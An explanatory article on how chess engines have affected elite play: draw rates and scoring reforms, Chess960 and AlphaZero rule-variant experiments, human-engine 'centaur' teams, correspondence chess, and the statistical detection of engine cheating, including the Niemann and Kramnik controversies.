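The Canadian player Qiyu Zhou counted the results of about 78,000 games from 1971 to August 2017 for ChessBase. Both players in each game were rated above 2600. Grouped by decade, Zhou's yearly figures do not show engines driving up the number of draws:

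| Period | Games | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–1979 | 1,658 | 63% |
| 1980–1989 | 4,356 | 61% |
| 1990–1999 | 16,600 | 52% |
| 2000–2009 | 22,360 | 54% |
| 2010–August 2017 | 33,471 | 52% |

These figures have serious weaknesses, some of which readers pointed out in the forum thread *Qiyu Zhou and the number of draws*. The data include rapid and blitz games, which produce more mistakes and became more common over the period. Many of the 1970s games may come from title matches and their qualifiers, where draws are frequent. A rating of 2600 also put a player much nearer the top of the world list in 1975 than in 2015.

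Sonas avoided the last problem by counting only games between members of the top 20. About 65% of these were draws in the early 1980s, barely 50% in the early 1990s, 60% around 2000 and 62% in 2011. The share rose during the years when engines became useful, but in 2011 it was still slightly below its level in the early 1980s.

The draw rate in elite chess then seems to have risen further. SmarterChess, in *Is Classical Chess Dead From Draws?*, analysed 2,096 classical games played from 2008 to November 2018 between players rated 2750 or more. The draw rate increased even after an adjustment for rating differences, and the probability of so strong a trend arising by chance was 0.00006. However, that calculation treats the games as independent, when a small group of players kept meeting each other, so it overstates the strength of the evidence. Qi (2026), in *Asymmetric reformulation of draw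 rules in chess*, puts the current elite rate as high as 65% to 75%.

The 2018 title match made the fear of draws widespread. Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana played for more than 50 hours and drew all 12 classical games, which had never happened in a title match. Carlsen won the rapid tie-break. But title matches had produced long runs of draws before engines were useful to players. Kasparov, quoted in The New Atlantis, later wrote that even in the early 1990s engines were "not very useful for serious training".

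| Title matches | Classical games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpov–Kasparov, five matches, 1984–1990 | 144 | 104 | 72% |
| Anand–Carlsen, 2013 and 2014 | 21 | 14 | 67% |
| Carlsen–Karjakin, 2016 | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| Carlsen–Caruana, 2018 | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Carlsen–Nepomniachtchi, 2021 | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Nepomniachtchi–Ding, 2023 | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Ding–Gukesh, 2024 | 14 | 9 | 64% |
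| Gukesh–Sindarov, 2026, first ten games | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| All matches since 2013 | 94 | 68 | 72% |

The share of draws in title matches since 2013 is the same as in the five matches between Karpov and Kasparov. The earlier figure comes from a single pair of players, whose first match alone had 40 draws in 48 games. Even so, it is hard to argue that engines have made draws more common in title matches than ever before.

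The current match in Geneva has also been less predictable than its eight draws suggest. Dommaraju Gukesh, the defending champion, and Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan drew the first four games. The second ended in a repetition of moves because Sindarov had prepared well for the cautious opening, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 2* (2026). Gukesh then lost the fifth game through a blunder, and Sindarov won the sixth after giving up a rook for a lesser piece in the opening, according to IANS's *World Chess Championship* (2026). ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026) calls the ninth game the most error-ridden and most enthralling of the match. Gukesh needed a win and chose the Modern Defence, a risky opening for Black, but Sindarov missed chances to punish it. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 10* (2026) reports another hard-fought draw, which left Sindarov two points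 ahead with four games to play.

### Other reasons for draws

Draws were becoming more common long before engines existed. The data scientist Randal Olson found in *A data-driven exploration of the evolution of chess* (2014) that draws had become about three times as common since 1850. In the 1920s the world champion José Raúl Capablanca worried about "draw death" and proposed a more complex form of chess to prevent it. Better players make fewer losing mistakes, whether they learn from books, coaches or engines.

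Players of equal strength also draw more often, and title matches tend to bring such players together. Carlsen and Caruana were only three rating points apart in 2018, as *Man and Machine* notes. Chance played a part too. If each game has a 72% chance of ending in a draw, all 12 games will be drawn in about one match in 50. Not all the games were quiet. In the first, Carlsen had a winning position with Black but let Caruana draw after 115 moves.

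Carlsen had a reason to accept draws because a tied match would go to rapid games, in which he was the clear favourite. In the 12th classical game he offered a draw in a position where many thought he should play on, and Kasparov criticised him for it. The offer reflected his chances in the tie-break at least as much as his preparation.

Incentives can also reduce draws. In the 1990s the organiser of the Linares tournament in Spain put a clause in many players' contracts that withheld their appearance money if they agreed a draw before move 40. The Independent found that games there were slightly longer and a lower percentage were drawn. Qi reports an unusually low draw rate in March 2026 among players rated 2700 or more, and attributes it partly to the Candidates tournament. Only the winner of the Candidates gets a title match, so second place is worth little more than last and players take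 more risks. One month of games is a small sample, but these players all had strong engines, so engines alone do not determine the draw rate.

Engines can still encourage caution indirectly. The grandmaster John Nunn told Sonas that many players feared a surprise the opponent had found with a computer, so they avoided sharp openings and chose solid defences such as the Berlin. This plausibly explains part of the rise in draws after the early 1990s, but more accurate play over the same years should also have led to more draws. None of the figures separates engines from the other causes well enough to show how much each contributed.

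### Faster games and new scoring

Organisers have tried to get more decisive games by giving players less time. Players make more mistakes in faster games, so a memorised opening helps less. FIDE's decision to count some faster games as classical, described earlier, fits this trend. In 2011 Kasimdzhanov, the former FIDE champion who played in Bilbao, proposed following every drawn game with rapid and then blitz games until somebody won. The Norway Chess tournament now similarly follows each draw with a single fast game, in which Black has less time but needs only a draw.

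Other tournaments use "Bilbao scoring", which gives 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw. Suppose a player can either take a draw or steer for a position that one side will certainly win. Under ordinary scoring, the gamble raises the player's expected score only if their chance of winning is above one half, but under Bilbao scoring the threshold is one third. Title matches need a different way to discourage draws, because Bilbao scoring has no effect in a match between two people. Each draw gives both players the same number of points, so the player with more wins is ahead under either system.

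Some events use the Sofia rules, which forbid players to offer a draw before a certain move. Sonas found that draws in fewer than 25 moves fell from almost 30% of top-20 games in the early 1980s to barely 10% by 2011. Short draws had been declining slowly since 1993, before either the Sofia rules or Bilbao scoring became common, so these changes can't fully explain the drop, though Sonas thought both might have contributed.

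At present, a game is a draw if the same position occurs three times. Qi proposes that White should lose for causing the third occurrence, while Black could still draw that way. Qi had Stockfish play itself from 100 common openings and found fewer draws under the new rule, with more wins for both colours. Punishing both sides for repeating increased White's advantage, because Black relies on repetition more as a defence. No one has yet tested the rule in serious human games.

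### Chess960

Chess960 removes memorised openings by changing the starting position. Bobby Fischer devised it, and its promoters now often call it freestyle chess. The pawns start as usual, but a random draw arranges the pieces behind them, and Black's pieces mirror White's. The bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, which allows 4 × 4 arrangements. The queen can then go on any of the six remaining squares, and the knights can occupy two of the remaining five in ten ways. The king must stand between the rooks, so these three pieces can fill the last three squares in only one way. That makes 4 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 960 positions, including the standard one.

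The players learn the starting position only shortly before the game. Someone who spent a week preparing each position would need more than 18 years to cover them all, and would then have to remember the results. General knowledge of attack, defence and endgames still helps, but the players have to think from the first move.

White still has an advantage when the pieces are shuffled. Qi cites a computer analysis of all the starting positions that gave White an average lead of 0.33 pawns, compared with 0.22 to 0.25 in Stockfish's usual evaluation of normal chess. The lead also varies with the starting position, so some games favour White more than others.

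FIDE held its first official world championship in this form of chess in 2019, when Wesley So of the United States beat Carlsen 13½–2½ in the final. Nakamura won the second in 2022. Carlsen and the German entrepreneur Jan Henric Buettner then built a private series called Freestyle Chess. On its 2025 tour, Vincent Keymer won the event in Weissenhaus, Germany, Carlsen won in Paris and Levon Aronian won in Las Vegas.

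The tour's organisers had planned to crown a world champion, but FIDE insisted that only it could award a world title, and players worried that taking part could cost them their places in FIDE's title events. Early in 2025 the organisers agreed not to use the title that year. The two sides later cooperated on an official championship in Weissenhaus in February 2026, which Carlsen won.

### AlphaZero tries nine new rules

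New rules are hard to judge because people need years to learn how to play well under them. Tomašev and colleagues, who included Kramnik, shortened this process by training AlphaZero from scratch on nine altered versions of chess. AlphaZero then played itself in each version, 10,000 times at one second a move and 1,000 times at one minute a move. The researchers varied each side's first ten moves so that the games would not all be the same.

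| Rule | Draws at 1 second a move | Draws at 1 minute a move | White's score at 1 minute a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal chess | 88.2% | 97.9% | 50.8% |
| No castling | 84.4% | 96.8% | 51.3% |
| No castling in the first ten moves | 90.0% | 98.5% | 50.4% |
| Pawns move only one square | 88.9% | 98.8% | 50.3% |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 86.1% | 97.1% | 51.1% |
| Pawns may move two squares from anywhere ("torpedo") | 71.9% | 89.4% | 54.0% |
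| Pawns may also move two squares from the third rank | 81.0% | 96.4% | 50.9% |
| Pawns may move backwards | 91.6% | 99.0% | 50.1% |
| Pawns may move sideways | 88.2% | 98.0% | 50.5% |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 87.8% | 98.1% | 50.8% |

More thinking time produced more draws under every rule, which supports the view that better play leads to draws. Only torpedo chess substantially reduced draws at the slower speed, and it also gave White the largest advantage. In normal chess, the game is drawn by stalemate when the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. Players have long debated making stalemate a win, but this change removed only eight draws per 1,000 slow games.

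Kramnik favours abolishing castling. Doggers, in *New AlphaZero Paper Explores Chess Variants*, quotes him as saying that this would end the "overwhelming importance" of opening preparation for years and force players to think from the start. He expects the effect to last only until players develop new opening theory. At the first no-castling tournament, in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of games had a winner, compared with about 3% of AlphaZero's slow games under the same rule. The Chennai players were far weaker than AlphaZero and had almost no experience of the rule, so their results are weak evidence of how often they would draw once they got used to it.

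Chess without castling might not take more memorising than normal chess. Tomašev and colleagues used the probabilities AlphaZero's network gives to each move to estimate how many sequences of ten moves by each side are worth considering. They found about 2.6 trillion in normal chess and 1.0 trillion without castling. But if White starts by moving the king's pawn two squares, there are about 40 times as many plausible continuations without castling as in normal chess. Black can't fall back on the Berlin Defence, because White's main reply to it is to castle.

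### Carlsen and the classical title

After beating Nepomniachtchi in December 2021, Carlsen said he had felt for most of the year that the match should be his last. Big Think quotes him as saying that the title "does not mean as much anymore as it once did". He left open the possibility of a match against Alireza Firouzja, then 18 and ranked second in the world. In July 2022 he confirmed that he would not defend the title, citing a lack of motivation, and Ding Liren won it the following year.

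Big Think attributes Carlsen's frustration to engines, which is plausible because he had long criticised the title match format and prefers faster games, where preparation matters less. But the reasons he gave were about motivation and what the title meant to him, and he had already won it five times. He has also kept playing classical chess, and won Norway Chess in 2025. His withdrawal is better evidence against long matches that require months of preparation than against slow games in general.

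Other players see gains as well as losses. Judit Polgár told The New Atlantis that working with engines had been a struggle because they often showed that her creative ideas were not good. The French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave said that players now take far-fetched moves seriously because an engine can quickly test them. He also warned that if people rely too much on engine lines, their brains will "not switch on" during a game.

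Sonas argues that draws are a fundamental feature of chess, and that organisers should discourage players only from abandoning positions with plenty of play left. By that standard, he thought the top players were doing well. In 2010, for the first time in decades, more than half of the draws between top-20 players lasted at least 15 moves after the players had left known positions.

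## People and engines playing as a team

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov arranged a match in which both players could consult an engine during play. He hoped that an engine's calculation and a grandmaster's planning would produce better chess together than either could alone. He called the format advanced chess. Human–engine teams later became known as "centaurs".

Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each had a computer beside the board with an engine and a database of a few million games. The Independent reported that they won two games each and drew two, and that Kasparov then won a five-minute play-off. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, concluded that the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculation. Ten games are too few to establish that, and by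 his own account the players had little time to consult their engines.

Skill with the software may also have mattered. The Independent's reporter had never seen anyone else use the program ChessBase nearly as fast as Anand, who beat Karpov 5–1 in the 1999 match. But Anand was also one of the best players in the world, so it is unclear from the score how much his skill with the software helped.

### The amateurs who won in 2005

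Freestyle chess allowed any number of people and computers on a side. (It is unrelated to the Chess960 series of the same name.) The first big event took place on the website Playchess in May and June 2005. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), about 50 teams from 20 countries entered a qualifier, and nine advanced to the main tournament, where titled players and leading computer teams joined them. Eight teams from the main tournament went on to knockout rounds. Each side had 60 minutes a game plus 15 seconds a move, and first prize was $10,000.

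Two versions of Hydra, with 16 and 32 processors, failed to reach the quarter-finals, although a larger version beat Adams decisively that month. Seven of the eight quarter-finalists were human–engine teams, six of them with titled players. The eighth, an engine playing alone on a four-processor server, lost to a grandmaster with a weaker computer.

An anonymous team called ZackS won the tournament. Many spectators suspected it of hiding a grandmaster, or even Kasparov. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified its members as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with American ratings of 1685 and just under 1400. They used three ordinary computers. In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2½–1½, though he also had engines and help from a colleague rated above 2600.

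Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process. A single win decided the final, but ZackS had also finished a full point clear in both the qualifier and the main tournament, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole run. "Weak" is misleading because it describes how the two men played without help, and they were experts at working with engines. Six of the quarter-finalists held chess titles, which suggests that chess skill was still useful.

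### What the person added

Cramton and Stephen describe their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked at most three candidate moves, either from experience or because their engines agreed on them. Each man analysed different lines, and they compared the evaluations of Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. If the engines disagreed, at least one was wrong, so the disagreement showed where to look harder.

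Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, gives an example of how much the choice of engine could matter. Erdogan Günes spent three and a half minutes on a move and then exchanged queens, because his engines rated a winning queen check as no better than a draw. In later tests on a four-core computer, Stockfish found the check in three minutes, Rybka in five, Komodo in seven and Fritz in eleven, while Houdini needed 80 minutes to show even a slight preference for it.

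The operator could also direct the search. If an engine searched 16 plies ahead, and the operator played out a promising line for eight plies before starting a new search, the engine reached 24 plies along that line. The operator had to guess which lines to extend, and Cramton and Stephen found this hardest in very complex positions. In one quarter-final game, the spectators' engines all predicted that ZackS would move a rook to e1. ZackS first used its rooks to tie down Black's pieces, then played the predicted move three moves later, when it was much stronger.

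Opening preparation gave ZackS its win in the final. Dobrov had been ready for the team's usual line in the first game, so in the third they switched to one that Stephen had tested in hundreds of online engine games. On move 16 they played a pawn advance that Stephen had found in a correspondence game. By then the added seconds had left them with more time than they started with, while Dobrov had used about six minutes. Engines playing alone were easier to prepare for. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how Alcala, a leading freestyle player, chose an opening in 2014 after seeing the same engine lose with it a few rounds earlier.

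People were also better at recognising plans and defences that extended beyond the engine's search. A fortress is a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break, even with extra material. Engines often overrate the stronger side's chances against a fortress because they count the material and find no immediate draw. The American correspondence player Jon Edwards once reached a position where engines recommended a line that won a pawn but would have let the defender block all progress on the dark squares. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) explains that he chose a different rook move, which led to an endgame he could win, though the engines of the time could not calculate that far.

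### How each contribution shrank

Comparing engines is most useful when they are about equally strong. Nickel notes that comparison became less important between 2007 and 2010, when Rybka was far ahead of its rivals. Later, relying on Rybka became a handicap. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Naroditsky "blindly followed" Rybka's first choice on move 15 against Stockfish and lost a pawn for nothing. In August 2014, Nakamura played Stockfish with Rybka's help and scored half a point in two games. According to *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* (2014), he then scored the same in two games without help, but with White and an extra pawn.

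As engines searched deeper, directing them by hand became less valuable. Nickel found that by 2014 an ordinary four-core computer correctly handled many positions, especially endgames, that had been too hard for engines on slower machines.

The advantage from openings lasted longer. In Nickel's 2014 figures, teams had won 24 games against engines playing alone, 20 of them with White. Since then, databases have made opening research available to everyone. Edwards lists one that records the analysis of other users' engines and another that evaluates every opening move with a neural network.

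In 2017, Edwards could still find winning ideas that engines could not. In one game that year, he had prepared a bishop move that seemed to lose a piece until a sacrifice four moves later. He says the decisive change came with strong neural-network engines, Leela and later versions of Stockfish, which evaluate long-term features of a position much better than earlier engines.

The drawbacks of having a person on the team did not shrink in the same way. People misread evaluations, enter the wrong move and lose time switching between programs. An engine playing alone loses no time this way and keeps searching while the opponent thinks. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, Ozymandia, a player in the 2014 event, complained that reports praised the quality of the chess but ignored how much blunders and missed games had affected the standings. Once a person's ideas rarely improve on the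 engine's, even a few such mistakes can cancel the benefit.

### When teams stopped outscoring engines

Teams were clearly ahead in 2005, but there is little evidence from later years. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing alone finished first among 112 entries in a freestyle qualifier in June 2007. Teams still did better overall in the series, which ended in 2008. Nickel says the teams' advantage was larger in all-play-all events, where they knew their opponents in advance and could prepare.

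Regan compared the quality of the moves instead of the results. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used Stockfish 4 to grade 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by engines alone. The teams played better by one measure but not by the other. They produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice, but slightly fewer than half of the best ones by average error.

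The best direct comparison comes from the Freestyle Battle of 2014, in which 30 entrants played each other at 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. They could decide before each round whether to play as a team or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, the two kinds of entry had met 96 times:

| Engine playing alone | Games | Team wins | Draws | Team losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 |
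| Cryptic, a private engine | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| Houdini | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 |

The teams scored 53½ points, or 55.7%, equivalent to a lead of 40 rating points. But they had White in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal colours they would have scored about 54%, a lead of about 30 points. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true advantage could have been zero. Part of any advantage may also have come from hardware, since teams often ran two or more computers. Against Cryptic, which ran on machines with 16 and 20 cores, they scored only 50%.

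A team led by Anson Williams of England won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20½ points out of 29, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). The result doesn't show whether teams are stronger than engines alone, because most entrants always played as teams. Ozymandias counted 89% draws in a similar event in 2017, compared with about 67% in 2014 (*IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*), but did not count teams and engines alone separately.

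At this speed, the teams' advantage was small and uncertain by 2014, and no later comparison is large enough to show what year it disappeared. Published dates for the end of the advantage differ partly because writers mean different events. An engine first finished ahead of the teams in a large event in 2007, but teams may have kept a small average advantage for years after that. The date also depends on the time limit, because an operator with days for each move can check far more than one with an hour for the game.

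### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have that extra time, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) still lets them use engines. ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* gives the limit as 10 moves in 50 days. In a February 2016 mailing list post, Tim cited an interview with the correspondence player Leonardo Ljubičić as evidence that people could still contribute at this pace.

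Before engines were strong, the best players won often. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Wins in the finals have since become very rare:

| World championship final | Games finished | Drawn | Drawn, without players who lost most of their games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th, started 2002 | 136 | 57% | About 70% |
| 32nd, 2020–2022 | 136 | 88% | 97% |
| 34th, started December 2024 | 54% of the total by August 2026 | 100% | 100% |

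The first row comes from the players' scores in *17th Correspondence World Championship (2002)*. Two of the 17 players lost 26 games between them, so the last column excludes their games. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* reports that one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in the 32nd final, which leaves four wins in the other 120 games. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) found only one ordinary win among those 120. At least one of the other three resulted from a clerical error in entering a move.

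Edwards won that title on tie-break with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from the clerical error and the other was against the player who lost 13 games, apparently mostly by forfeit. In the latest figures, from *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2026) writes that every finished game was "unfortunately" a draw. The unfinished games could still produce winners, since a player trying to win has more reason to play on.

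Edwards sees the main remaining hope in slow manoeuvres behind a fixed pawn structure. He tried this against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final, planning to lure a black pawn forward, one square at a time, to b3. By move 71 it had reached b5. Edwards believed he could force it further, but only by making more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let Osipov claim a draw. He opened the position another way, and the game was drawn on move 119.

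With so many draws, the results can no longer show what the person adds. A player who drew 97% of the games and won the rest would be only about 10 rating points ahead of the field. Someone who just played an engine's moves might do almost as well as the champion, but the finals do not include engines playing alone, so there is no direct test.

### Lasting partnership or temporary phase

Kasparov's account of 2005 became popular as evidence that people will remain useful partners for AI. The New York Review of Books has reissued the opening of his essay with a note linking the worries of the 1990s to those in recent essays about AI. The health-services company Optum uses the same story to promote combining people with machines, and says that a team plays better chess than either can alone. That was true of the best teams in 2005, but no later results show that it still is.

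The writer Gwern Branwen holds the opposite view. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) summarises it as a prediction that no useful partnership of person and machine will last more than ten years, because the person will soon be only a liability. Edwards shares the concern. He calls correspondence chess a "canary in the coal mine" and expects accounting, medicine, law and other professions to come under stress within a decade.

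The chess results support the view that the partnership was temporary, but they do not support a limit of ten years. Teams may still have had a small advantage at the 2014 event, sixteen years after León. The span is nine years if counted from 2005, when engines were already beating strong grandmasters, but the advantage seems to have lasted somewhat longer at correspondence speed. The results also do not prove that a person makes a modern team worse. *Chess as a prediction model of the artificial intelligence* argues against a lasting advantage for teams but concedes that the data to settle the question are lacking.

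Kasparov's narrower point about process has better support, since two amateurs beat assisted grandmasters. But the process consisted mostly of working around the engines' weaknesses, and it lost value as developers fixed those weaknesses.

A commenter on avturchin's post objected that a game with complete information and a limited set of moves is a poor model for most human work. Branwen replied that, in that case, Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should not have drawn general lessons from chess either. The objection applies to both readings. An engine can play a whole game of chess without help, but a partnership may last longer in work where people still have to decide what counts as a good result.

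## Cheating with engines, and how it is detected

Outside correspondence chess and a few special events, consulting an engine during a game is cheating. An engine on a phone now plays better than any champion, so a player who could look at one throughout a game would beat anyone. Before engines became this strong, a cheat needed help from a stronger person, which the very best players could not find, but today even the world champion could gain from a hint.

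### What a few moves are worth

One or two mistakes often decide a game, so a little help can change many results. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, estimated the effect by having Stockfish play itself with both sides limited to a rating of 1500. In some games, White received one or two moves from the full-strength engine at well-chosen moments. Keren averaged the scores over a million games for each condition. The last column shows these averages converted into rating points with the Elo formula.

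| Engine moves per game | White's average score | Gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | – |
| One | 0.705 | About 140 |
| Two | 0.822 | About 255 |
| One, estimated for human players | 0.63 | About 85 |

The human figure is lower because people waste more of their good positions. Keren found that, from equally promising positions, people on Lichess scored about 0.08 less per game than the limited engine at the same rating. Subtracting this from 0.71 gives 0.63.

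Nobody has measured the gain for grandmasters. They make fewer large mistakes that a hint could prevent, but they are better at winning from a good position, so the gain could be smaller or larger than 85 points. For comparison, Carlsen currently leads the world rating list by 12 points.

### Comparing a player's moves with an engine's

FIDE's standard statistical test uses Regan's model, which also produces the intrinsic ratings described earlier. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) explains the calculation. For each position the player faced, the model uses the engine's evaluations to estimate the probability, r, that an honest player of the same rating would play the engine's first choice.

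Adding up r over all the positions gives the expected number of matches. The actual number will differ from this by chance, and the typical size of the difference is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the sum of r(1 − r). The z-score expresses the player's excess of matches in standard deviations:

z = (M − Σr) / √Σr(1 − r)

M is the number of moves that matched the engine's first choice. Suppose a grandmaster plays nine games, which leave 250 positions to analyse after the opening moves are removed. The probabilities in this example are invented.

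| Kind of position | Number | Chance of a match (r) | Expected matches | Sum of r(1 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move clearly best | 50 | 0.90 | 45 | 4.5 |
| One move slightly better | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 24 |
| Several moves nearly equal | 100 | 0.35 | 35 | 22.75 |
| All | 250 | – | 140 | 51.25 |

The standard deviation is √51.25, or about 7.2 matches. If the grandmaster matches the engine 154 times, z is 14/7.2, or about 2, which indicates a very good but not extraordinary tournament. With 169 matches, z is just over 4. According to Turk and Polson, investigators in practice flag a performance at around that level. A similar calculation compares the average size of the player's errors with the model's prediction.

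The z-score accounts for how hard the positions were, but it also depends on an accurate rating for the player. Improving children, for instance, are often underrated. If the player in the example were underrated and the expected number of matches were 147 instead of 140, then 169 matches would give a z-score of about 3.1, which is much weaker evidence of cheating.

### False alarms among honest players

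If the model is accurate, about one honest performance in 31,600 reaches z = 4 by luck, so about three in 100,000 will cross that threshold. Turk and Polson point out that repeated testing across many players and events produces false alarms even when each test is sound.

How much a flag means depends on how common cheating is. The table assumes that the test detects half of all assisted performances.

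| Assisted performances per 100,000 honest ones | Assisted and flagged | Honest but flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 3 | 99% |
| 100 | 50 | 3 | 94% |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 61% |

The same z-score is thus nearly conclusive where cheating is common but leaves serious doubt where it is rare. In the last row, the chance that a flagged player is innocent is about two in five, not one in 31,600.

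Choosing whom to test after seeing the results makes the problem worse. Among 1,000 honest performances, the most remarkable will typically have a z-score above 3 by chance, and it will look suspicious to anyone who tests only that one.

### Why occasional help looks like a good day

Suppose the grandmaster in the example receives help with one move in each of the nine games, and would have chosen a different move each time without it. That adds nine matches with the engine's moves and raises z by about 1.3. About one honest performance in ten is at least that far above expectation. After ten such tournaments in a row, or 90 games, the combined z-score would reach about 4. Help in only some of the games would take even longer to detect.

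Turk and Polson tested a different method on simulated games. It uses both the number of accurate moves and when they occur. The overall risk of a false alarm stays below 1% even if officials check after every game. None of 400 simulated honest players triggered it in matches of up to 60 games. It detected 98% of players who had heavy assistance, typically after 14 games, and 46% of those with moderate assistance. Light assistance was almost undetectable. The simulated players followed the researchers' own formulas, so the method could do worse on real games.

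Investigators therefore also want evidence that doesn't come from the moves, such as a hidden device, a witness or unusual behaviour during play. Such evidence makes cheating plausible before anyone calculates a z-score, which moves a case from the bottom of the table above towards the top. The grandmaster Igor Rausis, for example, attracted suspicion when his rating climbed to nearly 2700 in his late fifties, but the decisive evidence was a phone that was found in a toilet he had used during a tournament in Strasbourg in 2019. He admitted cheating, and FIDE banned him for six years.

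### Safeguards at the board and online

FIDE's Laws of Chess forbid players to have an electronic device in the playing venue unless the arbiter has approved it. A player who brings one in normally loses the game. Arbiters may inspect clothing and bags. Organisers of leading events use metal detectors, and many delay the live broadcast of moves so that outsiders see each position too late to help.

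FIDE's Fair Play Commission investigates suspected cheating confidentially and can refer cases to FIDE's Ethics and Disciplinary Commission. Regulations in force since November 2024 give the Fair Play Commission authority over "all cheating-related matters, including false accusations" (quoted in FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025*, 2026).

Online players are usually at home, with no arbiter in the room. Chess.com, the largest chess website, relies mainly on analysing games after they finish. Its page *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* reports that the site examined about 20 million games a day in early 2025. When a user reports an opponent, the site almost always runs an automatic review of that player's games.

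Chess.com closed 130,000 accounts for breaking the rules in March 2026, including 18 that belonged to titled players, according to its *Fair Play Update* for that month. It closed 152,000 in January, or 0.52% of active users (*Fair Play Update*, January 2026). The share had been about 0.3% in mid-2025, as TarjeiJS reported in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*. The rise could reflect more cheating, better detection or both, because closures count only the violations that the site has identified.

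The January figures imply about 29 million active users. If Chess.com tested each of them once a month and closed every account with a z-score of 4 or higher, it would wrongly close about 900 accounts a month. At a threshold of 5, it would wrongly close about eight. A site of this size therefore needs a much stricter threshold than a single tournament, or other evidence to support the statistics.

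Since September 2025 Chess.com has also required everyone playing for money to run Proctor, its monitoring program, and it says engine cheating in prize events has fallen significantly. The site closed an average of 20 titled players' accounts a month from June to August 2025 and 14 a month from October to January. This drop is weak evidence for the claim, because many of the closures came from ordinary games and the number rose again in March.

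Chess.com used to deal privately with most titled players who cheated. Korley's *Fair Play Titled Player Closure Process* announced that the site would publicly mark a titled player's account as closed if the player cheated in a prize event, or in casual games after receiving a second chance.

### Carlsen and Niemann

On 4 September 2022 the American grandmaster Hans Niemann, aged 19, beat Carlsen with Black at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day without explaining why, and many people took this as an accusation of cheating. Niemann said he had cheated online at the ages of 12 and 16, but never over the board. Two weeks after withdrawing, Carlsen resigned an online game against Niemann after one move. He then said in a statement that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

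In October Chess.com published an investigation of the games Niemann had played on its site. It concluded that he had probably cheated in more than 100 of them, some with prize money at stake, as Front Office Sports reported in *Report Alleges Chess Grandmaster Cheated in Over 100 Games*. That was far more than he had admitted. But Chess.com said it had no direct evidence that he had cheated against Carlsen in St. Louis or in any other game over the board.

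Niemann denied the wider allegations and sued Carlsen, Chess.com, Nakamura and others for $100 million, alleging defamation and a conspiracy to keep him out of events. In June 2023 a federal judge dismissed the competition-law claims and declined to hear the rest, including defamation, so the court never decided whether the accusations were true. The two sides settled in August. Chess.com allowed Niemann to play on the site again but stood by its report. Carlsen acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence of cheating in the St. Louis game and said he was willing to play Niemann in future.

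FIDE's investigation did not find that Niemann had cheated over the board. In December 2023 its ethics commission fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless or unfounded accusation. A player can therefore have reasonable grounds for suspicion even if a full inquiry later finds no cheating. This distinction came up again in the case against Kramnik.

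### Kramnik's accusations

From September 2023, former world champion Kramnik posted frequently about suspected cheating in online chess. His main target was Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly blitz tournament for titled players, which he called "Cheating Tuesdays". In May 2024 he published a list of 12 leading players under that label. He also wrote repeatedly about individual grandmasters, including Nakamura, David Navara of the Czech Republic and Daniel Naroditsky, a popular American teacher and commentator.

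Much of his case rested on long runs of excellent results. Such runs are less surprising the more games a player has played. A player who wins 90% of blitz games against weaker opponents has a 1.5% chance of winning the next 40, but over 10,000 games should have about 15 separate winning streaks of at least 40. Active online players play thousands of games, so anyone who searches their records for unusual streaks will find some.

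FIDE's Fair Play Commission asked several experts to review the claims. The grandmaster and economist David Smerdon applied Kramnik's settings to Chess.com's top 50 blitz players and found their streaks consistent with normal variation. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's or Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games. As argued above, this result cannot rule out very light assistance by any player, but the games did not support an accusation.

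Naroditsky, who had denied cheating, died in October 2025, aged 29. Friends told FIDE that the allegations had devastated him and that he had become obsessed with proving his innocence. Kramnik denies that his statements contributed to the death. The Fair Play Commission mentioned the death but did not claim that Kramnik's statements contributed to it.

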